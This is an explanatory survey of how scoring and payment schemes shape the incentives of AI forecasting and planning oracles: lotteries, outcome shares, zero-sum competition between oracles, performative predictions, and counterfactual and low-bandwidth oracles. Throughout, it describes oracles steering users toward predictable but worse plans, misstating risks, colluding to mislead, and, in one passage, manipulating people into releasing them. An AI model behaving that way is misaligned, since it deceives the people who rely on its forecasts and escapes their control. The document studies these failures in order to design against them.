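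Rewarding an oracle for improving on an earlier forecast gives it a different reason to steer the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because it didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

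Othman and Sandholm studied a user who consults one oracle and always takes the plan with the best forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure both that this user gets the best plan and that the oracle does best by describing that plan honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the user prefers. Designers would like to use such rules because they don't require anyone to write down what the user values.

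With only two outcomes, the reason is fairly simple. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximize its expected score only by reporting honestly. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the forecaster no reason either to lie or to be honest. Suppose a project's chance of success is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who knows which it is can expect a higher score than one who knows only the overall chance of 50%. If the rule is also symmetric, an honest 25% and an honest 75% have the same expected score, so both must have a higher expected score than an honest 50%. An oracle scored by such a rule will therefore prefer the user to pick Plan B.

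### Choosing by lottery

Chen and colleagues, extending 2011 work by Chen and Kash, solve the problem by having the user choose a plan at random. After reading the forecasts, the user gives every plan some chance of being chosen, though the best plan's chance can be close to 100%. The user then scores the forecast for the chosen plan and divides the score by that plan's chance of being chosen.

If Plan A has a 90% chance in the lottery and Plan B has 10%, the oracle can expect

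0.9 × (score for A ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for B ÷ 0.1) = score for A + score for B.

The lottery's chances cancel out of the expected score, so the oracle gains nothing by changing them. With the log score, an oracle that reports honestly on both plans has an expected score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 20% for Plan A lowers this to −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.478.

Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never grades. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen, students can expect the same grade as if the assistant had graded every question.

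Chen and colleagues use the same idea to prove that every plan needs some chance of being picked. Suppose the lottery never picks some plan, and two oracles disagree only about that plan. Any report has the same expected score for both oracles, so the same report is best for both, and at least one must be misreporting its belief. There are technical exceptions with a single oracle, but Chen and colleagues show that these cover so few possible reports that they are unlikely to matter.

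This method strictly rewards honesty about the full range of outcomes for every plan, including the risks. But the user must sometimes carry out a plan that everyone expects to be bad, and the oracle has to believe that the user will do it. Scores also become erratic when a plan has a low chance of being chosen. If a plan has a 1% chance in the lottery, its score is multiplied by 100 on the rare occasions when it is chosen. Hudson points out that a model would need a lot of training data to learn from such rare events. A company could easily use a lottery to choose between two web page designs, but a town with money for only one flood scheme could not.

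When many users face the same choice, there is another way to remove the advantage of predictable plans. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, estimate the *p*(1 − *p*) part of the Brier penalty and subtract it. If *n* users adopt a plan and it fails for a fraction *f* of them, the corrected penalty for a forecast *q* is

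(*f* − *q*)² − *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1).

If ten towns install the same pumps, three sets fail, and the oracle had forecast a 10% chance of failure, the squared difference between the forecast and the observed failure rate is 0.04. Subtracting 0.023, the estimated part of this due to chance, leaves a penalty of about 0.017. On average, the penalty equals (*q* − *p*)², the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so an honest oracle's expected penalty is zero whether or not the plan is predictable. The method works for any plan with at least two observed outcomes.

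The corrected penalty removes the reward for steering but does not punish it. An oracle that describes Plan A as worse than it is and Plan B honestly also has an expected penalty of zero, because no town builds Plan A. Combining the corrected penalty with a lottery over all the plans would make an honest report on every plan the oracle's only best option.

### Paying the oracle with a share of the result

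A user who can't choose by lottery can give the oracle a stake in how well the plan works. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one plan and predicts its outcome, and a user who always follows the recommendation. They call a payment scheme proper if the expert can never do better than to recommend and predict honestly. Apart from some degenerate cases, every proper scheme amounts to giving or selling the expert shares that pay in proportion to the user's benefit.

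Suppose the town gives its oracle one point for every million of net benefit. The oracle expects 18 points from the levee and 9 from the pumps, so it does best by recommending the levee. But it has no incentive to report its estimate of 18 million honestly, because its score doesn't depend on the estimate it reports.

Selling the shares at a rising price solves this. Say each share pays one point per million of benefit, and the price rises steadily from zero, reaching *q* points once the oracle holds *q* shares. An oracle that expects 18 million will stop at 18 shares, because any more would cost more than they are worth. The town can therefore read the oracle's estimate from the number it buys. The oracle can also just state the value *q*, and the town can pay it

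*q* × *y* − *q*²/2,

where *y* is the actual benefit in millions. If the oracle really expects *m*, its expected payment is

*m*²/2 − (*q* − *m*)²/2.

The second term penalizes a misstated value, much as the Brier score does. For plans with a positive expected benefit, the first term rises with the plan's value. The corresponding term in the Brier score depends instead on how predictable the plan is. Honestly recommending the levee earns 162 points on average, and honestly recommending the pumps earns 40.5. If the oracle recommends the levee but exaggerates its value to 25 million, it earns an average of only 137.5.

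The town must never let an oracle hold a negative number of shares, because the oracle would then profit from a bad plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the same restriction applies when a user consults several experts. An adviser who can influence a company's decisions must not be able to bet that the company will fail, even though a trader in an ordinary market can.

### Why these payments can't reward honesty about risk

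For anyone who wants a planning oracle to state risks, the most awkward result in the same paper is its Theorem 3.1. A proper scheme can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest statement of its expected value, but it can't strictly reward honesty about anything else in the plan's range of outcomes. If two reports give the recommended plan the same average value, the oracle can expect the same payment for both, however different the risks they describe. (The theorem leaves out plans whose average is the best or worst value possible, and reports that rule out something that could happen.)

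For example, the levee's average benefit of 18 million comes from a 30% chance of gaining 88 million and a 70% chance of losing 12 million. An oracle could instead report that the levee is almost certain to bring 18 million, and no proper scheme would give it a lower average reward for this false report.

A proper scheme must pay the same for all honestly described plans with the same average value. Suppose a scheme paid more for an honest report on a steady plan worth 18 million than for an honest report on the risky levee, which has the same average value. It would still pay more for the steady plan if the levee were worth a few dollars extra, so the oracle would recommend the steady plan even though the levee was better.

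The report that the levee is almost certain to bring 18 million cannot earn more than the standard payment under any true risks that average 18 million, because the oracle would then gain by lying. When the report is true, it earns exactly the standard payment. Its expected payment is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. If shifting those probabilities while keeping the average at 18 million lowered the expected payment, the opposite shift would raise it above the standard payment. So no such shift can change it, and the report earns the same whether it is true or false, as long as the true average is 18 million.

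Adding a bonus for accurate risk estimates would again give the expert a reason to recommend a bad plan because its outcome is easier to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a best plan with many equally likely outcomes and a bad plan with one certain outcome. If the best plan has ten equally likely outcomes, an honest expert's expected score is 0.1 for the best plan and 1 for the bad plan, on a version of the Brier score where higher is better.

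A proper scheme gives an oracle no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth about risk. A slight outside influence, such as a human grader's preference for reassuring reports, could therefore determine what the oracle says.

A town can count the harm from a sudden levee failure as part of a plan's value, so that the oracle's share falls when people get hurt. The oracle would then have good reason to recommend a safer plan, but still no reason to state the chance of failure. If only two outcomes matter, such as whether or not the town floods, the town can calculate their probabilities from the average value, so the oracle doesn't need to state them.

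The town can also use an ordinary scoring rule for facts that the plan doesn't affect. Suppose the council has a private survey showing whether the town is on exposed ground. The oracle could forecast the survey's result and recommend a plan for each possible result. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the council can strictly reward an honest forecast of the survey without making the recommendations worse. A similar reward would work for next year's rainfall, but not for the chance that the levee fails, because that depends on the plan.

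### Adding a small bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues describe a scheme that strictly rewards an honest account of the recommended plan's risks. The oracle's reward is the user's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus Δ times an accuracy score, also from 0 to 1. The number Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two plans. An oracle that steers the user to a worse plan therefore loses more than Δ in expected benefit and gains at most Δ from accuracy. It does best by getting the user to pick the best plan, and the accuracy score then gives it a reason to describe that plan's outcomes honestly.

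This is compatible with Theorem 3.1 because Oesterheld and Conitzer require a payment scheme to work whatever the oracle believes, even if it thinks two plans are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues rule out near-ties by assuming that the user knows a minimum gap between the plans. They also assume that the user takes the plan with the best forecast, that the report affects the outcome only through this choice, and that no confounder affects both the choice and the outcome. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the user also follows the recommendation and outcomes depend on the chosen plan, so the known gap is what allows the stronger result.

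Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of the best possible result, worth 1, and the worst, worth 0. A safe plan is certain to bring a middling result worth 0.48. Using a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest oracle can expect an accuracy score of 0.75 for the gamble and 1 for the safe plan:

| Δ | Expected payment for the gamble | Expected payment for the safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5075 | 0.49 |
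| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The gap between the plans is 0.02. With a Δ of 0.01, the oracle recommends the gamble, which has the higher expected benefit. With a Δ of 0.2, it recommends the safe plan because the accuracy bonus outweighs the lost benefit.

Keeping Δ small also weakens the reward for honesty. Suppose the oracle recommends the gamble but understates its risk, reporting an 80% chance of the middling result and a 10% chance of each extreme. With the smaller Δ, it loses only about 0.005 on average, while luck moves its reward up or down by about 0.5.

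Boeken and colleagues suggest that a user might know the gap Δ when deciding on, say, a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. This is much less plausible for a planning oracle that searches widely, because a search through a thousand levee designs will almost certainly find several worth nearly the same, which brings Δ close to zero.

### Making oracles compete

Hudson keeps a symmetric scoring rule but has the user consult two or more oracles instead of one. Each oracle forecasts the consequences of every plan. The user then scores each oracle on the chosen plan by subtracting the average accuracy of the other oracles from its own, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the user to a predictable plan makes forecasting easier for every oracle, so none of them gains an advantage.

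The user also needs a rule for handling disagreements. In Hudson's main version, the user takes the most favourable forecast for each plan and then picks the plan that looks best. Using the log score for the example with true chances of 50% and 25%, the expected scores are:

| Reports | Plan chosen | Oracle 1 | Oracle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle 1 gives A 20% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
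| Both give A 20% | B | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle 1 gives B 60% | B | −0.25 | +0.25 |

When both oracles understate Plan A, neither loses anything, but either could gain 0.22 by switching to the true 50%, which would make the user choose Plan A. Hudson's proof uses the same reasoning. In an equilibrium, where no oracle can gain by changing only its own report, every oracle has an expected score of zero. If the oracles exaggerate a bad plan enough for the user to choose it, or if one of them understates the best plan, some oracle can get a positive score by reporting honestly. So in every equilibrium the user gets the best plan, and every oracle describes that plan's outcomes honestly, including its risks.

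Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. The oracles have no incentive to lie about the plans that the user doesn't choose, but they usually have no strict incentive to be honest about them either. A user who wants honest forecasts of several plans can choose among them by lottery. The lottery can leave out any plan that would be a disaster, which the method of Chen and colleagues doesn't allow.

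The scheme can handle many plans. The user can split them in half, ask the oracles to compare the halves, keep the better half and repeat until one plan remains. For 1,000 plans, this takes about ten comparisons.

The proof avoids Theorem 3.1 by assuming that every oracle knows the true probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their limit to several experts when each may have private information that could change the decision. In one of their examples, one expert already knows the best plan, so the user can safely reward another expert by the Brier score. Oracles that all know the truth are in a similar position, since no single oracle can mislead a user who can rely on another.

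Chen and colleagues' energy example shows that honest forecasts can lead to a bad decision when one oracle knows more than another. Suppose the better-informed oracle correctly gives solar a 1/3 chance of success, the other gives it 2/3, and both correctly give wind 2/5. A company that takes the most favourable forecast for each investment will choose solar, the worse investment, even though the better-informed oracle wins the accuracy contest. Averaging the forecasts gives solar 1/2 and leads to the same mistake.

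Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences was more likely to choose actions with forecasts that better matched those preferences. Training accounted for how each forecast would affect the user's choice, which gave the models a direct incentive to steer it.

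Models that Hudson trained for accuracy alone became the most accurate about the actions the user chose. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy across all eight actions and the user's benefit kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive for it. Training a model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as removing the incentive. The results changed little when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score or had the user average the forecasts. This is encouraging evidence that the theory can work in practice, but choosing among eight actions is much simpler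 than the choices a town faces, and Hudson could measure the simulated user's preferences exactly.

### From paid experts to trained models

To reward an oracle with a share of the result, somebody has to define and measure the result. If the town counts only its own avoided damage, the oracle can be rewarded for a levee that protects the town but floods the village across the river. Hudson similarly objects that it is often hard to specify everything a person values. A plan can also change what the user values or reports. If the oracle's reward depends on the council's yearly ratings of its own satisfaction, a plan that makes the council easier to please will bring a higher reward. Lotteries and zero-sum scoring can train the forecasts without a measure of value, but the user still has to decide which outcomes are better.

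All these methods also assume that the oracle has no other interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor will choose the hall if the chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 30%. Reporting 41% raises the forecaster's expected Brier penalty by only 0.11² ≈ 0.012, so even a small kickback would outweigh the added penalty.

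Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster so that the payment and the private benefit together form a proper scoring rule. The mayor could use the Brier score and add the value of the kickback whenever the ceremony takes place in the park. To do this exactly, the mayor must know how much the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier also shows how to limit the incentive to lie and the resulting harm when the mayor knows this amount only roughly. For a trained oracle, the private benefit might come from another part of its reward, and developers may not know how strongly that part affects its advice.

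Delay is a more basic obstacle, because every method scores the oracle on actual outcomes, and a levee may take decades to fail. Developers could reward the oracle for earlier results, such as the final cost of construction, but this would encourage it to recommend plans that look good early.

Training on past decisions avoids the wait and doesn't reward the oracle for steering, since its forecasts could not have affected choices people had already made. But records of past decisions have the same confounding problem that makes levees look dangerous, and an oracle trained only on them may behave differently once people start to follow its advice.

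Zero-sum scoring also depends on the oracles not colluding. If both understate how good Plan A is, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Either oracle could score higher by telling the truth while the other lies, which gives each a reason to break the agreement. But two copies of one model might reason the same way and both keep to the false report.

Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, shows that some cooperation between oracles is harmless or even helpful. When a user averages the forecasts of three or more oracles, a single honest oracle may be unable to correct the others. But if groups of oracles can coordinate to improve their scores, the result that oracles report honestly holds for any number of them. This result covers only groups that care about their scores. Oracles that shared a preference for certain plans could mislead the user together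 and still have a total score of zero.

The theorems describe what an expert would do if it understood the payment scheme and maximised its expected reward, and a trained model might do neither. Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to steer. It might search possible reports for the one with the highest expected score. Companies might keep the models that score well and discard the rest. A model that learned to forecast from past records might begin to steer when it can influence events. Developers might also create powerful models by some method other than the usual small adjustments to a network's weights.

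Reinforcement learning on live decisions is a more direct way for a model to learn to steer users toward predictable plans. If the model happens to write reports that lead users to such plans, those reports will score well, and training will make similar reports more likely even if the model doesn't understand the scoring rule. Hudson's simulation made the link between forecast, choice and score as direct as possible, so it shows that models can learn to steer but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would teach them to.

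Strictly proper decision scoring rules can also be used to train agents. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used them in simulations to train several agents that each held part of the relevant information. The agents faced a series of choices and saw only the result of the chosen option, as a town does after it builds a levee. Unlike a town, however, a simulation can repeat such choices as many times as learning requires.

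## Predictions that change what they predict

Even after a town has decided to build a levee, publishing the levee's chance of failure can change that chance. A high estimate may lead the council to spend more on upkeep, which makes failure less likely. It may also lower house prices behind the levee, or persuade residents to leave early when the river rises, so that a failure hurts fewer people. Researchers call a forecast a performative prediction when making it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers take that route that it becomes congested.

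An oracle can therefore affect how a plan turns out even if it has no influence on which plan the user picks.

### One correct forecast, several or none

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the formal reply to two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts that win or lose votes for the leading candidate. All three argued that a forecaster can in principle publish a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

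Suppose that if nobody publishes a forecast, the town does only minimal upkeep and the levee has an 8% chance of failing within thirty years. If the oracle publishes a chance of *p*, the council does more upkeep and the true chance becomes

*R*(*p*) = 8% − 0.6*p*,

down to a minimum of 2%:

| Published chance of failure | True chance after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 8% | 3.2% |
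| 10% or more | 2% |

Only the 5% prediction is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people have read it and acted on it. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of *R*, because *R*(*p*) = *p*.

At least one fixed point exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. The true chance can't be lower than a published chance of 0% or higher than a published chance of 100%. Since *R* has no jumps, the published and true chances must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%.

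People's reactions may not be continuous, however. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics consider the continuity assumption so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies. For example, a council might pay for levee repairs only if the published risk of failure is above 5%. Say the levee has a 2% chance of failing with repairs and an 8% chance without. No number the oracle publishes can then be correct, because the true chance is 8% if it publishes 5% or less and 2% if it publishes anything higher.

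There can also be several fixed points. In a town that pays for upkeep out of property taxes, a published risk of 5% might leave house prices and upkeep unchanged, so that 5% is correct. A published risk of 20% might drive buyers away and force the town to cut upkeep until the risk is 20%.

### Choosing among true answers

When several forecasts would be correct, the choice between them affects what happens. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. The chance of success becomes 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9. Announcing 0.8 would also be correct, but that forecast is unstable. If it were slightly lower and people kept updating it to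 match the resulting chance of success, it would drift down to 0.1.

An oracle that is always truthful can therefore still determine whether the startup will probably succeed or probably fail. Checking its calibration would not reveal this, since all three answers are correct.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't give the oracle a sensible way to choose between the two forecasts either. The expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the oracle would have no reason to prefer the startup's success to its failure. If the pessimistic forecast were 0.05 instead of 0.1, its expected penalty would be only 0.0475, and the oracle would score best by giving the forecast that makes the startup likely to fail. The same preference for predictable outcomes leads an oracle to steer users towards predictable plans, but here it affects the outcome of a single plan.

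A calibrated predictor can still cause outcomes that are hard to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration on the outcomes it causes and still have the largest expected error of any predictor in its class. Of the founder's three answers, 0.8 is as truthful as the others but has the highest expected penalty, 0.16.

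### Why the best-scoring forecast can be false

An oracle trained to maximize its score may not give a self-consistent answer at all. In the first town, where upkeep rises steadily with the published risk, an honest forecast of 5% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the oracle publishes 10% instead, the council does more upkeep and the true chance falls to 2%. The expected penalty is then

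0.02 × 0.98 + (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.026.

The forecast is five times too high, but it scores better because a levee that almost never fails is easier to predict. The exaggeration happens to make this town safer, although the council bases its upkeep spending on a false number. In a town where bad news leads to less upkeep, the best-scoring forecast could be one that understates the risk.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast may not be self-consistent, meaning that it may not match the outcome probabilities after people react to it. This can happen even when there is only one self-consistent forecast and people react weakly. If reactions vary smoothly and have no special relationship to the scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is almost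 never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

They also measured the size of the error in 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the same distance as wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was at least 0.138.

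With only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. But the rule must penalize mistakes at some probabilities enormously more than the same mistakes at others, so a model trained on it might forecast well at probabilities near two-thirds and badly near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

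Changing the training method works better. Developers can train the oracle to predict the outcomes that followed its last forecast, treating them as fixed data, then publish the new forecast and repeat. The training then doesn't reward the oracle for changing the outcomes. If the first town starts with a forecast of 8%, the true chance becomes 3.2%. The next forecast is 3.2%, which leads to a true chance of 6.1%, and the one after that leads to about 4.4%. The numbers settle at 5%. For the numbers to settle, people's reactions must be weak enough relative to the way the training penalizes errors, a general condition set out by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. In this example, the true chance must change by less than one percentage point for each point of change in the forecast.

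For the council that pays for repairs only above 5%, the forecasts would alternate between 2% and 8% forever. Where there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches. This prevents the oracle from choosing a fixed point to improve its score, but the process could still settle on the bad outcome. The process is also very slow for levees, because each round of training needs records of how often they failed.

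### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the incentive to influence events by scoring an oracle only when nobody sees its answer. They assume the worst about the oracle, that it is arbitrarily intelligent and would use its answer to manipulate people into releasing it if this brought a reward. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", *E*, in which the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero, its episode ends, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

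*I_E* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity it predicts, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I_E* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the report. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this a counterfactual oracle.

They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 on its own and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, the one that would have come true, was 10.5. The network learned to predict the profits in erasures almost perfectly, but its error on published predictions never went away.

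In the first flood town, a counterfactual oracle would report an 8% chance of failure. It would gain nothing by exaggerating to 10%, because it gets no reward when the council reads the answer. But once the council has read it, the true chance is 3.2%. A counterfactual forecast of deaths likewise describes a flood in which nobody had read the warning, and a forecast of house prices leaves out the report's effect on buyers.

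Training such an oracle on plans is awkward because people must carry out the plans even when the forecasts are erased. Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors actually try the treatment when an erasure occurs. Similarly, some towns would have to build their levees without seeing the forecasts, so people who may live behind an unsafe levee would get no warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids this by making the erasure hypothetical. The oracle chooses the answer that would be most accurate in a model of the world where everyone sees a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. However, its records contain no blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests that it could learn instead from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would tell them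 as little about this one as a blank screen would.

The protection also fails if people can get the answer elsewhere. If an erasure leads the town to ask a second oracle, the first has to predict what happens when the town reads the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the influence of its own forecast but accounts for the other's. The only stable result is for both to predict the same fixed point, so the original problem returns.

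### Heitzig's objection and possible replies

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. It is based on the premise that nobody will read it, which is false because the founder intends to read it. If her success depends on what she and her investors believe, the answer doesn't tell her how likely she is to succeed.

Holtman points out that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want the predictions to turn out false because somebody acted on them. A council that reads "8% if nobody responds to this report" learns the risk of doing nothing, and if the risk is lower afterwards, the warning worked. The report should state the condition, though, because a council that mistakes 8% for the risk after extra upkeep may pay for a second round of repairs it doesn't need.

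Defenders can also try to make the imagined world more like the real one. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining that a much simpler system answers in the oracle's place with fixed probabilities. If the stand-in always gives a 4% chance of failure, the oracle will predict the true chance after the council reads 4%, which is 5.6%. After the council reads 5.6%, the true chance is about 4.6%, so the forecast is off by one percentage point instead of nearly five. Whoever chooses the stand-in has some influence over the answer, but the oracle doesn't.

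Another option is to assess the effect of publication separately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor with no goals of its own, suggests having a second copy of the system assess whether revealing the first copy's answer could cause harm, without altering that answer. The paper also acknowledges that if a hypothetical scenario contradicts the training data, almost any probability might seem valid.

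These replies don't help the founder much. She could ask for the counterfactual chance and then estimate how her investors will react to it, but predicting that reaction is the hard part of her question.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no, or the names of companies. Its reward covers only the current question, so that it has no reason to spread a harmful message over several answers.

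This makes it hard for an oracle to persuade people to release it, but its answer can still change the outcome. If the oracle has to name the neighbourhood where house prices will fall most, naming one may be enough to make its prices fall. The worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by picking it. The design is safer when the best answer would be the same whether or not anyone read it, which Armstrong and O'Rorke call "top answer preserving". Asking which of three flood plans would prevent the most damage may often meet this condition, since residents' reactions could change the amount of damage without changing which plan is best.

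They also suggest a way to score recommendations when there is no obvious correct answer. A research funder, for example, could support the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. A regional government that pays for flood defences in many towns could do something similar, but a single town could not.

The larger problem for a planning oracle is that a short list of safe messages can't cover the possible consequence estimates. A table giving one whole-number percentage for each of three plans has about a million possible versions, too many to check one by one. Dividing the report among several oracles doesn't solve this. Two oracles with 32 safe messages each can produce 1,024 combinations, and a combination may be dangerous even if each message is safe by itself.

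### A forecast for each plan

A forecast of the form "if the town does this, then that will happen" can avoid the problem when people react to it only by choosing a plan. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Suppose policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and that distancing always works. A forecast above 50% leads to distancing and few infections, while a lower forecast leads to no distancing and many infections, so no single forecast can be right. But the oracle can say that many infections are certain without distancing and won't happen with it, and both statements remain true whatever the policymakers do.

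If *F* is the forecast, *A* the plan and *Y* the outcome, this works because

P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*).

Once we know the plan, announcing the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. The equation holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the plan and no hidden factor affects both the plan and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that, if we know only which of these things can affect which, a correct forecast for each plan is guaranteed to exist if and only if the plan blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome. If any other connection is possible, people could react in a way that makes every forecast wrong.

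For the council that pays for repairs only when the forecast chance of failure is above 5%, the solution is to report a 2% chance of failure with repairs and an 8% chance without them. A forecast for "building the levee" is less reliable, because the report can still affect upkeep, evacuation and house prices after the town has chosen the levee. The oracle can make some of these part of the plan, for example by specifying a fixed upkeep contract and a yearly evacuation drill. House prices are harder to include because they depend on the decisions of many buyers who read the report.

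An oracle's forecast can influence the outcome of a plan that leaves too much open. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying what to order. If the oracle predicts that the professor won't enjoy the meal, the professor orders something cheaper. Specifying plans in more detail reduces this influence but greatly increases the number of plans the oracle has to forecast.

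An oracle may not have an incentive to give correct conditional forecasts, even when they exist. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the designers know nothing about how the forecast affects the choice of plan, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast even for the plan that people adopt. This could happen if every roughly honest report led the town to choose a plan whose outcome was hard to predict, while a false one led it to choose a plan whose outcome was easier to predict. The user's decision rule therefore affects the oracle's incentive to be honest.

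### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence events and tries to remove the oracle's choice of how. His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one. Write *f*(*C*) for the true probability after the oracle announces the set *C*. A reader may narrow the set down and act as though the oracle had reported only part of it, so Heitzig requires that

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

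The set must contain every probability that could result from someone acting on all or part of it, and nothing else. Many sets may qualify, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists, because adding probabilities to a set never removes a possible reaction. The calculation starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, then keeps adding the probabilities that result from people's reactions until no new ones appear.

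For the council with the 5% rule, the baseline risk without an answer is 8%. Announcing 8% leads to repairs and a 2% risk, and announcing 2% leads back to an 8% risk. The smallest set is therefore {2%, 8%}, which is correct even though no single number is. The conditional forecast is more useful, since the council also learns from it which risk goes with repairs.

In the town where upkeep rises steadily with the published risk, suppose the oracle must report a range and the council reacts to its midpoint. The baseline is again 8%, and announcing 8% lowers the risk to 3.2%. Announcing any narrower range between these two numbers leads to a risk that also lies between them, so the oracle reports "3.2% to 8%". This is much vaguer than the single self-consistent answer of 5%. Because Heitzig's rule always includes the no-answer baseline, it can produce a wide range even when only one number would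 prove correct if announced.

Heitzig works out an example in which the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because someone who starts at 0.4 and keeps updating will end up at 0.1. A baseline above 0.8 could have led to the optimistic answer instead. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-consistent number, which gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9. This version treats success and failure equally but gives the founder very little information.

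The oracle no longer chooses the answer, but its designers must choose between these versions and decide what the world would look like without an answer. They also need to know how people would react to many reports that the oracle never publishes, but, as Heitzig acknowledges, each outcome is evidence only about the report people actually saw.

### Evidence from trained models

A performative oracle can reduce its errors by predicting the existing situation better or by moving people into a situation that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors believe it, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets the highest possible score. The example shows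 that an incentive to steer exists, but a trained model might never learn to act on it.

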